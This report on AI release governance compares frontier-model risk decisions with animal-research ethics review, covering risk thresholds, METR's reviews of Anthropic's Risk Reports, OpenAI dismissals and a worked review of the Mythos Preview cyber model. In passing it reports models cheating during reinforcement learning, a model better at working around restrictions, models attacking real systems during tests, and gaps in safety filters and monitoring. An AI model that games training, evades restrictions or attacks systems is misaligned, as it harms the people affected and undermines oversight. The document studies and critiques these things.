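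The release did not break the rule, because OpenAI has to halt only until it has specified safeguards. The "Critical" label meant that Astra needed more protection, but did not commit the company to keeping it from the public. A reasonable argument for release is that the same skills help defenders repair their software. OpenAI could make that argument openly if its rules included benefits. Under the current rules, readers can learn that OpenAI considered the safeguards sufficient, but not how much the model's value influenced that judgement.

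OpenAI was also rewriting its Preparedness Framework at the time, as Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August. OpenAI said it wanted to bring its safeguards together across training and deployment, so the new rules may well be stricter. But a company that can rewrite a limit just as a model reaches it is not bound by it the way a scientist is bound by the Directive.

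### Risk thresholds

Koessler and colleagues argue that a limit on risk is better in principle than a limit on capability. The risk from a model that is skilled at biology also depends on how many people would misuse it and how well society could respond. A company can state different risks in the same unit, such as expected deaths, and spend its safety budget where it would prevent the most harm. A regulator that limits risk can also let companies choose the cheapest or most effective way to meet the limit.

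The main objection is that nobody can yet estimate these risks reliably. A strict limit also gives a company a reason to produce a low estimate. Koessler and colleagues suggest that different assessors could estimate different steps of an attack, making it harder for any one of them to steer the total. Another difficulty is that someone has to decide how much a human life is worth and how cautious to be. Companies already make these judgements whenever they release a model, so a published limit would at least let other people dispute them.

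Other industries offer little agreement on where to put the limit. For an accident that kills 1,000 people, the acceptable probability ranges from one in a million to one in 100 billion per year, depending on the industry and country. Dutch nuclear regulators make their limit 100 times stricter each time the number of deaths rises tenfold:

| Deaths | Highest acceptable probability per year |
|---|---|
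| 10 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 100 | 1 in 10 million |
| 1,000 | 1 in 1 billion |

Extending this rule to a pandemic that killed 10 million people would set the limit at one in 100 quadrillion per year, and nobody could show that an AI company met it. Evidence must be able to show when a company has broken a limit for catastrophes, even if that requires a less strict limit than the Dutch formula gives.

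Even the low end of Anthropic's range for novel biological weapons, about one in 200,000 per year, is five times the most lenient of these limits for a disaster that kills 1,000 people. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because Anthropic's range covers every attacker, with or without AI, while an industrial limit usually covers one activity. But a developer that calls such a risk "low" should explain why it uses a different standard from other industries.

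A limit also has to specify which risks it covers. American regulators once set separate limits for debris, toxic gas and blast from a rocket launch, each at 30 in a million. They later replaced these with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three together. An AI company with separate limits for biology, cybersecurity and misalignment could meet each one and still impose more total risk than anyone intended.

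### The pause commitment that Anthropic dropped

Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, came close to setting a limit that no benefit could outweigh. It defined a series of capability levels and the safeguards that each one required. Anthropic committed to pause if a model was about to reach the next level before the safeguards were ready. It dropped that commitment in February 2026, mainly because it expected competitors to carry on.

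Williams and Freund report another reason, which applies to any limit a company enforces on itself. Anthropic would have needed very expensive safeguards or a pause if it reached a new level, so it had an incentive not to declare that it had. This could have misled the public about the risk.

The company also changed its next threshold for AI research. Under the old policy, it was a model that could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic. It is now a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. Anthropic made protection against theft by the most capable governments a recommendation for the whole industry. It kept its existing safeguards for chemical and biological weapons, which apply whatever competitors do.

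In place of the pause, Anthropic now has to explain in its Risk Reports whether the benefits justify the risks. A company has an incentive to underestimate its risks whether it follows a fixed limit or weighs risks against benefits, but weighing also lets it exaggerate the benefits.

Williams and Freund already doubted that Anthropic would ever have paused, so they think the loss is smaller than it looks. They suggest the company could have made more modest promises that did not depend on what its competitors did, such as requiring the board to approve any model above a certain capability. Anthropic could keep such a promise without falling behind, and outsiders could check whether it had, though board approval alone would not stop a dangerous release.

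### A limit on how far AI may exceed people

On 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead OpenAI, proposed in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* that the whole industry limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, quotes them as saying they "would rather never build superintelligence" than give up humanity's control over its future. Taken literally, this is a limit that no benefit can outweigh, not even a cure for every cancer.

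The working limits would be more flexible. Developers would have to prove that their safeguards work before crossing each new threshold, and the limits could loosen as safety techniques improve and people become more capable. Altman and Brockman do not think alignment alone would be enough, because people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned system if it were vastly beyond their understanding.

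A shared limit would address Anthropic's worry about falling behind, since every developer would stop at the same point. But developers would need a way to measure it. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, reports that Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI proposed perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of four means that the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choasing among four equally likely next words. A lower perplexity means better prediction, so no developer could go below a set perplexity without adequate safeguards.

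However, perplexity would not reflect some gains in capability, because reinforcement learning can make a model better at tasks without making it better at predicting text. A limit on perplexity alone could therefore push developers towards more reinforcement learning, and models have learned to cheat during this kind of training.

Like computing power, perplexity is only loosely related to risk, so it would be more useful for choosing which models to examine more closely than for deciding whether a project may proceed. Developers would also have to agree on the perplexity at which they would stop.

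### Replacing the weighing with two tests

Gutfreund would replace the weighing of harms against benefits with two separate tests, and an animal experiment would have to pass both. The experiment must have some benefit for society, and the harm to the animals must be minimal and scientifically justified, however large the benefit.

He has two main reasons. The first is that most animal experiments are basic research, whose benefits emerge only from many studies combined. A committee that tries to predict the benefit of a single study will therefore tend to favour popular subjects. The second is that weighing can make the animals worse off. Suppose a researcher could test a drug on either mildly or severely ill mice. The mildly ill mice would be enough to show whether the drug works, but success in the severely ill ones would seem to promise more, so a committee might approve the crueller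 experiment.

The first test is easy to pass, since Gutfreund would generally accept that research at an accredited institution produces useful knowledge. To stop pointless experiments, he would require each question to rest on earlier work. He imagines a scientist who wants to play loud classical music to mice for 12 hours a day, then kill them and examine their brains. The committee would ask for evidence that classical music in particular should be expected to change the brain, but not whether the answer matters. Without that evidence, the scientist would have to start with a more basic and less harmful question.

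For AI, the second test would be an improvement. A developer would have to make the risk as small as possible however valuable the model was, so it could not use the promise of medical breakthroughs to excuse weak safeguards. It would also have to take the smallest step that served its purpose, such as giving the protein model to 200 laboratories before anyone else.

The proposal also has serious gaps. Gutfreund separates the question a scientist asks, which he thinks should be free, from how she treats her animals, which a committee should control. A developer cannot separate the two as easily, because the ability to design proteins is the source of both the benefit and the danger. It is also unclear what counts as "minimal". A company could always add another month of testing or another layer of monitoring, and the only complete safeguard is not to build the model. To decide when to stop,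 the company would have to compare the cost of the next safeguard with the harm it would prevent, so it would still be weighing one against the other.

The larger problem is that the two tests could permit a release that risks a catastrophe. Suppose the protein model is useful and the company has added every practical safeguard, but releasing it to the laboratories would still add a one in 1,000 chance per decade of a pandemic that kills millions. Gutfreund's rules would allow the release, because the model has a benefit and the company cannot reduce the harm any further while still providing it. He can accept this result for mice because the harm in each experiment is naturally limited, but the harm from a catastrophe is not. A developer that adopted his tests would also need a fixed limit on the remaining risk. With a limit of one in 10,000 per decade, for example, it would have to withhold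 the protein model until it found a safer way to provide it.

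## Who judges, and how the judgement is checked afterwards

A limit of one in 10,000 per decade gives little protection if the company that wants to release the protein model also decides whether the model meets that limit. Someone else needs the power to refuse the release, and someone needs to check later whether the estimate was right. Animal research has rules for both, but in the few tests researchers have made, the rules worked less well than intended.

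### Advice and the power to refuse

In Britain, people at the immunologist's own university would judge her study first. Every establishment that breeds or uses animals for research must have an Animal Welfare and Ethical Review Body, which typically includes scientists, animal-care staff, a vet and one or more lay members. According to the Animals in Science Committee's *Review of harm benefit analysis in the use of animals in research* (2020), a summary of advice for these bodies, they make a provisional harm-benefit analysis and advise the university whether to support the application. The Home Office then carries out the formal analysis and has the legal power to refuse the application.

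Many of the local bodies also let no application reach the Home Office without their approval. The immunologist's colleagues can therefore stop her study but cannot authorise it. In AI, by contrast, the developer's own executives usually give permission, though outsiders may advise.

The default when reviewers cannot decide matters as much as who the reviewers are. Under Article 36 of the Directive, a project may not begin without a favourable evaluation, so the mouse experiment cannot start while the evaluators are undecided. The company, however, can release the protein model even if an outside reviewer cannot decide whether it is safe enough.

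Lay members' particular task is to spot research the public might find ethically contentious. A vet can judge how much a lame mouse suffers, and a statistician can judge whether 240 mice are enough, but neither has special knowledge of whether the findings are worth the suffering. A lay member of a panel on the protein model could ask, without any training in biology, why the general public needs a tool for designing proteins. But lay members depend on the experts for their facts, and 10 specialists can easily outvote one lay member.

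The published summary of a project can discourage applicants from exaggerating, because the public may later be able to compare what they promised with what happened. The Directive lets a country require the summary to state whether and when the authority will assess the project afterwards. If a country does this, it must later add the results to the summary.

### Whether two committees would agree

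Plous and Herzog's 2001 experiment, described earlier, tested whether a proposal's outcome depends on who reviews it. It covered 150 proposals, three from each of 50 American committees. The first and second committees' decisions counted as agreement only if they matched more often than chance would produce. If two committees each approve 80% of proposals at random, they will both approve 64% and both reject 4%, so they will agree on 68% by chance.

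The real committees' decisions failed this test, even for proposals that involved painful or fatal procedures, where one might expect the most care.

Some disagreement between committees is legitimate. A committee may know that its own surgeons have done an operation 100 times, and the Animals in Science Committee accepts that local bodies will reach different conclusions about benefits because their members have different expertise. Such differences could explain why the committees' decisions were only weakly related, but hardly why they were not related at all. The committees in the experiment were American and did not have to weigh harms against benefits explicitly, so it is only indirect evidence about European evaluators.

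Agreement would not have shown that the committees were right either, since two committees that approved everything would agree perfectly. But if a second panel with the same file on the protein model would be as likely to refuse it as to approve it, the decision depends on luck. Whoever runs an AI review could cheaply measure how often panels disagree by sending one file in 10 to a second panel without revealing the first panel's decision.

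### The British review of 2017

The Animals in Science Committee replaced the Animal Procedures Committee as the British government's adviser on animal research. It does not license individual projects, so it can examine how well the licensing works. A subgroup led by Gail Davies looked at past licence applications, recent research and international policy for the committee's *Review of harm-benefit analysis in the use of animals in research* (2017). It concluded that harm-benefit analysis was still a legitimate way to evaluate animal research, and made 27 recommendations for improving it.

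The subgroup's main criticism was that people had treated the analysis mostly as a prediction made before a project starts. It wanted reviewers to reassess the harms and benefits during the work, partly so that they could recognise when a project was no longer justified. Since 2014, British laboratories have had to report how severely their animals actually suffered, so reviewers can compare this with the forecasts.

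John Landers, who chaired the committee, pointed to a gap in how evaluators judge benefits. Safety tests required by regulators account for most of the procedures that cause severe suffering, yet evaluators treat the substances tested alike, whatever their purpose. The exceptions are products such as cosmetics and tobacco, for which Britain forbids animal testing. Landers asked whether a new food colouring offers the same benefit as a drug that might save lives. Testing the colouring does protect consumers, but they would not need that protection if the colouring were never made, so the value of the product should count.

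A more doubtful recommendation is that reviewers should count as a harm every procedure that currently attracts public concern. A rat does not suffer more because people dislike the experiment, and public sympathy tends to favour dogs over rats. It would be better to treat concern as a reason for closer examination and a fuller explanation. Public alarm about an AI model likewise gives the developer a reason to show its reasoning, but it is not evidence that the model is dangerous.

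### METR's review of the February report

METR is the nearest thing to an outside evaluator in Anthropic's process. It has reviewed parts of both Risk Reports but had no vote on any of the models. Its work on the February report is still the clearest example of what a second reader can find.

Anthropic's "very low" rating for automated research rested mainly on the survey of 16 employees mentioned earlier, which asked whether Claude Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) identifies several problems with the survey, including that its lowest answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. An employee who put the chance at 1% would have given the same answer as one who put it at 45%, so no set of answers to that question could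 have shown that the risk was very low.

Five of the 16 employees at first gave a higher answer. Anthropic contacted those five to clarify what they meant, but not the employees whose answers were reassuring. It then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. One of the five had never directly answered the question, and METR (2026) objected that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a no.

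Anthropic said that the five had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection, and that the employee with the missing answer "was clearly answering something different". METR saw only summaries of these conversations, but had no reason to believe that Anthropic had put strong pressure on anyone. As an adviser, METR had no power to refuse, but it could still get a mistake corrected. It expected Anthropic to correct the count, and wrote an updated version of its review without that complaint.

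METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. It relied on its own tests of Opus 4.6 and on months of public use without any credible report of the model automating a dangerous field of research. An evaluator deciding before release would not have had the evidence from public use, and METR wrote that without outside evidence it would probably have asked for much more information. Under a rule like Article 36, approval would probably have been delayed until Anthropic ran a better survey or found other evidence.

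### More access and more redaction

METR did three rounds of work on the two reports, under different terms each time. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based on the least information.

| Subject and date of review | What METR could use | Anthropic's power over publication | What Anthropic removed |
|---|---|---|---|
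| Automated research, February report (May) | The report, some private documents and answers to questions | Redaction and veto | Nothing |
| Misalignment, August report (October) | Anthropic's internal version of the report | Redaction and veto | Nothing |
| Automated research, August report, with a separate study of acceleration (November) | The private report, internal data and interviews | Redaction of non-public information | Most of the key evidence in the acceleration study |

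Anthropic redacted more from the review for which it had shared the most information than from any other. A review contains little to redact if the reviewer saw few secrets, so an unredacted review is not necessarily a sign of openness. It is more useful to ask what the reviewer saw and whether the reviewer could reveal that something was missing.

The November work was far more thorough than the earlier reviews. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR assigned the equivalent of two and a half full-time people for 11 weeks. The team held about 15 interviews and examined data on test scores, computing, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment from Anthropic but accepted free use of the company's models, mostly to analyse data.

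METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the models covered by the August report was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. That threshold concerns AI that could compress two years of progress into one, so it matters a great deal whether AI has doubled the company's pace.

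In its public report, Anthropic wrote that the speed-up was "not yet" a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate more likely to be too high than too low, but added that a factor above two seemed plausible. METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

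Anthropic's public wording was defensible, since its best estimate was below the threshold of two. But the estimate was too uncertain for anyone to be confident that the true value was below two, and the public wording left that out. A company judging whether it has crossed its own threshold will be tempted to round in its own favour. An outside evaluator with access to the private figures could have insisted that Anthropic publish the range.

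METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised by a multiple near 1.3 or 3, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. These figures do not show whether Anthropic crossed the threshold, because the threshold's baseline is the pace of 2018 to 2024 and METR used a later period.

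Readers cannot examine most of the evidence behind these judgements. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence the reviewers found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers". This is a good reason, because if the evidence shows which methods speed up research, publishing it could help less careful companies build dangerous models sooner. METR could still share its main conclusions freely, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

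The redactions still make METR's conclusions harder to check, because much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations. Readers could reasonably take METR's word for a simple count, but other experts need to see the evidence to dispute how METR interpreted it. European law also protects applicants' confidential information, but the authority that makes the decision can read it. The equivalent for AI would be to show the full evidence to a second group of reviewers who had promised to keep it secret, and let them publish whether they agreed.

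The Next Web reports that Anthropic also gave its model Mythos 5 access to internal messages, documents and code, then asked it whether the draft August report misrepresented or left out anything important. The review took 24 minutes. It described the section on misalignment as largely faithful, but criticised one part as "more reassuring than the full record supports" and objected that Anthropic had entirely redacted an informative incident. Anthropic called the criticisms fair and published them. A review this fast could be a useful extra check on every draft, but it cannot replace an independent one, because Anthropic trained the model and the report was about whether such models can be trusted.

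### The dismissals at OpenAI

Outside reviewers get much of their information from a company's employees, so their independence depends partly on what happens to employees who talk to them. In October 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) gives both sides' accounts.

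OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". The company called this a breach of trust and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It did not say publicly which information they had mishandled or how.

The researchers denied wrongdoing. Korbak said he was told he was dismissed for how he had communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face incident. He said that talking to METR was his job and that OpenAI gave him no further details. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems open to monitoring. The researchers' letter said he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. Balesni believed OpenAI had dismissed the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

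Outsiders cannot tell who is right without knowing what the researchers shared and what the rules allowed. A company has good reasons to control some information, even when the recipient is a safety organisation. For example, details of an unfixed security flaw could help someone steal a model. Someone could also break a confidentiality rule while sincerely trying to improve safety, in which case each side's account would be partly true.

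The dismissals could weaken independence even if all three were justified. If employees can't tell which conversations with a reviewer might get them fired, they will say less. The researchers feared this was already happening. According to Bot Mutiny's *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing* (2026), they addressed their letter to three of OpenAI's own oversight bodies, including the Safety Advisory Group, whose members the company's leadership appoints. An external body that could hear both sides in private would have been better placed to settle the dispute.

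### Retrospective assessment under Article 39

The Directive also requires a retrospective assessment of some projects after they end. This is compulsory for every project that uses non-human primates or includes severe procedures. For the rest, the evaluators decide at the start whether to require one, although a country may exempt projects whose procedures are all mild or non-recovery. The immunologist's arthritis study, rated moderate, would need an assessment only if her evaluators asked for one, but the eight-week version would need one automatically if they rated it severe.

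The competent authority carries out the assessment, using documents that the researchers supply. It has to establish three things:

- whether the project achieved its objectives
- how much harm it did, including the number and species of animals and the severity of the procedures
- what others could learn from it about replacing animals, using fewer or hurting them less.

Article 39 does not require the authority to repeat the harm-benefit analysis. If the immunologist found that blocking the protein made no difference, and twice as many mice as expected became severely lame, the authority would record both facts but would not have to decide whether the study had been worth it. The assessment would also probably miss benefits to patients, which might take 15 years to appear.

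The Directive's rules on projects do not require evaluators to consult earlier assessments when they approve new work, so those assessments affect later approvals only if someone reads them. The Animals in Science Committee sensibly suggests that local bodies use the results when they judge applications for the same or similar procedures. The simplest improvement would be to require applicants to attach the assessment of their last similar project and explain any difference between what they predicted and what happened.

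An authority also has limited power to act if a project's prospects worsen after it has started. Article 44 lets the authority withdraw an authorisation if the researchers break the terms. But if another laboratory answered the immunologist's question halfway through her study, she could continue without breaking them. The British committee recommends a mid-term review because the chance of achieving the benefits may have changed by then.

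Anthropic's duty to review earlier reports and decisions is broader in one respect, because it applies regardless of how severe the harm was. The reviews also take place every three to six months, which suits a field where models change quickly. The weakness is that Anthropic reviews itself, whereas in animal research an authority draws the conclusions from documents the researcher supplies.

### Eleven months without filters

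The August 2026 Risk Report gives an example of what a later check can find. Anthropic's biological-weapons filters did not cover its outside contractors for 11 months, from May 2025 to April 2026. The Next Web reports that the contractors, who rated or tested the models, produced about 133 million exchanges in that time. The setting that turned off the filters also kept these conversations out of Anthropic's normal review systems.

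Outside companies had hired the contractors, and many of those companies could not have screened out even the less capable attackers that Anthropic worries about. Anthropic acknowledged that before April 2026 such an attacker could probably have got a job testing its models.

Anthropic had another model, Claude Sonnet 5, search everything the contractors had written for misuse of the gap. Sonnet 5 marked 1,197 conversations as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, and 378 came from exercises in which contractors tried to get dangerous answers. Staff read the remaining 62 and a random 30 from the exercises. They found a few conversations containing information with both harmless and harmful uses, but no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic thinks it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world risk.

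That is reassuring, but the search could have missed an attacker who took a job as a tester and hid real requests among the exercises, because staff read the smallest share of those conversations. If three of the 378 conversations had been malicious, a random sample of 30 would have missed all three about 78% of the time. A small team could have read all 378 in a few days.

The discovery led Anthropic in August to revise its February risk rating for known chemical and biological weapons from "very low" to "low". The February report had not considered the contractors' platforms as a source of risk. Anthropic deserves credit for correcting the published rating when it could have corrected only its software. But ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) calls the change a "quiet retroactive downgrade". Anthropic published it in a 186-page document four months after the filters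 came back on, and readers relied on the old rating until then.

Nobody required Anthropic to reopen the decisions that had depended on the old rating. Its February risk-benefit determination rested mostly on the finding that risks were low. A rating one step higher on a verbal scale might not have changed the result, but Anthropic should have had to show that.

A later check also depends on someone deciding to look. Anthropic discovered that its models had attacked real systems during tests only after it reviewed 141,006 past runs, a review that Mowshowitz notes followed the events at OpenAI. It reported three incidents. If it had checked a random 1,000 runs, it would have had about a 2% chance of finding even one. In a follow-up letter, the office of Rep. Casar, an American congressman, complained that Anthropic had not fully answered what period and models the runs covered, or whether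 it could affirm that there were no other incidents. An evaluator with access to the records could have checked both.

### Why nobody can recall open weights

Anthropic could fix the contractor problem because the conversations took place on its own systems. It turned the filters on and searched the old transcripts. Separately, a few contractors had obtained unauthorised access to its models, and Anthropic contained that incident within 90 minutes of learning about it.

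None of this would work for an open-weight model, because people run their own copies. The developer has no accounts to close or transcripts to search, so it may never learn that someone has misused the model. It can publish a safer version, but a person who wants the dangerous one will keep it. If 10,000 people downloaded the protein model in its first week and 99% of them deleted it when the company asked, 100 people would still have copies that work as well as the original, and they could make more.

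A check after the company publishes the weights could still improve its next decision, as retrospective assessment can for animal experiments, but only a check before publication can affect this one. The company could offer the model on its own servers for six months, search the records for misuse and failed safeguards, and then decide whether to publish the weights. This would be a useful test of the model's abilities but a weaker one of how people would behave, since an attacker who knows the company is watching might wait for the weights. It would also delay research that needs direct access to them.

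### Rules for reviewing a frontier model

These cases suggest six rules for reviewing the protein model, or any frontier model that could do catastrophic harm. The numbers are starting points and should change with experience.

1. Somebody other than the developer appoints the reviewers, for fixed terms, and the developer cannot dismiss them. At least two are lay members who speak for the people who would bear the risk. Developers can pay into a common fund, but no reviewer's income should depend on being invited back.
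2. The reviewers see everything that the executives see, including private drafts and internal disagreements. If the developer withholds something, the reviewers record the fact and assume that it would have counted against release.
3. The developer states in writing, before the review starts, what employees may tell the reviewers. An outside body hears any accusation that an employee went too far, before the developer can dismiss anyone for it.
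4. The developer may not proceed without a favourable written finding. If the reviewers cannot decide, the answer is no for the time being, and they have to list the evidence that would change it.
5. The reviewers publish their finding before release, with any dissent and a description of what they had to leave out. If a published rating turns out to be wrong, the developer corrects it within 30 days and repeats any weighing that relied on it.
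6. The approval includes the date of the first later check, no more than three months after release. The reviewers then examine whether the safeguards covered all users and whether the predicted benefits have begun to appear. A serious incident brings the date forward, and the results go into the developer's next application.

The fourth rule needs a law or a binding contract, because reviewers are only advisers if the developer can overrule them. Until one exists, a developer could promise that its board will vote on any release the reviewers oppose and publish its reasons the same week. This would be weaker than the Home Office's power, but an executive would at least have to defend the release in public.

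Such reviews would cost little compared with training the models, although developers may object that they take too much work. METR's November assessment took about 27 person-weeks for one kind of risk. At that rate, a company that released six major models a year would need about 14 full-time reviewers to cover four kinds of risk in each. Finding 14 qualified people who don't work for a developer would be harder than paying them. Waiting 11 weeks to release a finished model is also a problem when competitors are releasing theirs. The reviewers could shorten the wait by starting while the model is still in training, so that only the final tests remain when it is ready.

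## A worked review: withholding and then releasing Anthropic's Mythos-class models

In April 2026 Anthropic announced the model Claude Mythos Preview and decided not to release it to the public. Two months later it released a slightly more capable model to the public, with safeguards that block most requests for help with hacking. No authority had to approve either decision. But Anthropic published much of its evidence at the time, so we can fill in the review that a panel could have written in April and check it against later events.

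### What Anthropic decided in April

Mythos Preview is unusually good at finding flaws in software and writing exploits, which use those flaws to attack computers. According to Anthropic's system card of 7 April, it could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human guidance. The company gave this as its main reason for withholding the model.

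*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports a test in which models tried to turn known flaws in the Firefox browser into working exploits. Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's previous best model, succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training also asked Mythos Preview to search overnight for a way to take over a computer remotely, and by morning it had produced a complete exploit. Anthropic had not trained the model specifically for this. The skill came with general improvements in coding and reasoning, so a developer could not easily have left it out.

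Carlini and colleagues expect such models to eventually help defenders more than attackers, as earlier bug-finding tools did. The danger is in the meantime. When they wrote, over 99% of the flaws Mythos Preview had found were still unfixed, and an attacker with the same model might have found many of them too.

Anthropic therefore shared the model with organisations that could repair important software before other developers built comparable models. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names 11 partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and mentions over 40 more organisations that build or maintain critical software. They could use the model only for cybersecurity, and Anthropic offered up to $100 million of free use. The programmer Simon Willison supported the restriction the same day in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds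 necessary to me* (2026).

Anthropic states in a system card footnote that its decision to restrict Mythos Preview "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements". The policy covers four threats, and as rud.is (2026) points out, hacking is not one of them. For those four, Anthropic concluded that catastrophic risk remained low. It could therefore have released the model to everyone without breaking its policy. It deserves credit for holding back, but it could also have dropped the restriction at any time.

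### A review dated 7 April

A panel meeting that day could have compared four options:

- general release to anyone
- restricted release to the Glasswing organisations
- use inside Anthropic only
- a delay, in which Anthropic keeps the model internal for three months, improves security and then shares it with the same organisations.

The panel needs to know how long the company's lead will last. Anthropic wrote only that it "will not be long" before such capabilities spread. The review assumes six months, in line with Alex Stamos's estimate that month for open-weight models.

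Anthropic put the worldwide cost of cybercrime at around $500 billion a year, or about $42 billion a month, which gives a rough scale for the harm. Suppose attackers with free use of Mythos Preview would add a tenth to this, roughly $4 billion a month. Suppose also that repairs by the Glasswing organisations prevent $2 billion of later damage for each month of head start after the first, which they need to get started. Finally, suppose that after a general release defenders would gain $3 billion a month, because more of them would take part, and people using the model for other work would gain $1 billion a month.

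Outsiders may gain access to a restricted model. If each of 50 organisations has a 0.6% chance of letting an outsider in, there is about a one in four chance that at least one does. Attackers who used that access for two months would do $8 billion of damage, so the expected damage is about $2 billion.

In the completed form below, D marks entries from the documents Anthropic published on 7 April, and J marks illustrative judgements, including every dollar figure.

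| Entry | General release | Restricted release | Internal use only | Three-month delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harms | D: Attackers, including non-experts, could exploit flaws before anyone fixes them. J: $4 billion a month | J: A one in four chance of a leak, with an expected cost of $2 billion | D: Misalignment risk is very low, but higher than for earlier models | D: Same as internal use. J: Half the leak risk afterwards, or $1 billion |
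| Benefits | J: $3 billion a month for defenders from the second month, and $1 billion for other users | D: Partners can repair widely used software first. J: $2 billion a month from the second month | D: Staff can find flaws and report them | J: $2 billion a month, but only in months five and six |
| Evidence | D: 181 Firefox exploits, against 2 for Opus 4.6. J: Strong on the model's skill, weak on what attackers would do | D: Thousands of serious flaws found, few yet fixed. J: Strong on finding, weak on fixing | D: Six weeks of internal use, and errors in Anthropic's monitoring and testing | J: None on how much three months would improve security |
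| Who bears the harm | D: People who depend on banks, hospitals and power grids | J: The same people, if access leaks | J: The same people, if a rival's model reaches attackers before repairs begin | J: The same people, with less time for repairs |
| Who gains | J: Customers, attackers and Anthropic | D: Partners and people who use their software. J: Anthropic, through reputation and later sales | J: Mainly Anthropic | J: The partners, three months later |
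| Safeguards | D: Not yet good enough against hacking | D: Selected partners, who may use the model only for cybersecurity | D: A 24-hour alignment review before wide use, then monitoring | D: Anthropic plans to try new safeguards on a less capable model |
| What would change the verdict | J: Wins if attackers would add less than $2 billion a month | J: Loses its advantage if repairs are slow and a rival is close | J: Wins if leaks would cost over $10 billion | J: Wins if leaks would cost over $6 billion and better vetting would prevent them |

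Internal use is the baseline, because Anthropic was already using the model that way. Restricted release gains $10 billion over five months and loses $2 billion to possible leaks, a net gain of $8 billion. General release gains $21 billion and loses $24 billion, a net loss of $3 billion. The delay gains $4 billion and loses $1 billion, a net gain of $3 billion. The panel would therefore have chosen restricted release, as Anthropic did.

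Using internal deployment as the zero point leaves out the decision to allow it. Staff had used the model since 24 February, six weeks before the announcement, so a review in April came too late to make that decision. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) describes the model as better than its predecessors at working around restrictions, and reports errors in the company's training, monitoring, evaluation and security. Anthropic did not think these errors posed significant risks with this model, but wrote that the same standard "would be insufficient for more capable future models". The panel should have reviewed internal use separately in February, when refusing it was still possible.

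### How the verdict moves

The table shows the result for each option, in billions of dollars, after changing one or both of the assumptions the panel would most likely argue about.

| Option | First estimate | Defenders' gains halved | Rival in three months | Both changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General release | −3 | −10.5 | −3 | −6 |
| Restricted release | +8 | +3 | +2 | 0 |
| Internal use only | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
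| Three-month delay | +3 | +1 | 0 | 0 |

Restricted release remains the best option if only one assumption changes, but its advantage is much smaller. If both change, sharing the model with the partners is no better than withholding it, and the panel would have to decide on other grounds, such as whether it trusted the partners to protect their access.

In this example, general release isn't worthwhile even if a rival is about to match the model, though people often argue that it would be. A closer rival narrows the gap between general and restricted release from $11 billion to $5 billion, but it shortens the period in which defenders benefit as well as the period in which attackers do. In practice, a closer rival makes delay useless, so the partners would need access at once. Anthropic normally gives software makers 90 days to fix a flaw before it publishes the details, so with a three-month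 lead, many repairs would arrive just as attackers got a comparable model.

The result depends even more on how much damage attackers would do. If they did $2 billion of damage a month instead of $4 billion, general and restricted release would both come out $9 billion ahead, and below that figure general release is better. The Firefox test shows that the model can write exploits, but not how many criminals would use them or how much they would steal. A panel with a spare week should have used it to ask insurers and the police about both.

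The panel would also need a fixed limit on the risk of the worst cases, such as an attack that shut down a national power grid. Anthropic's policy did not contain such a limit for hacking.

### What had changed by June

Anthropic extended access to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2 June 2026). It estimated that for most of them, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Each had to meet security requirements before getting access. Even so, if 200 organisations each had the 0.6% chance of a leak assumed above, the chance of at least one leak would rise to 70%. The expansion was still reasonable if the new organisations' repairs were worth as much as the first group's, but the panel should have asked for better protection of access in return.

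In the same announcement, Anthropic wrote that a general release would need highly robust safeguards, and that it knew of no developer that had yet built them. A week later, on 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and called the model's safeguards "robust enough for a general release".

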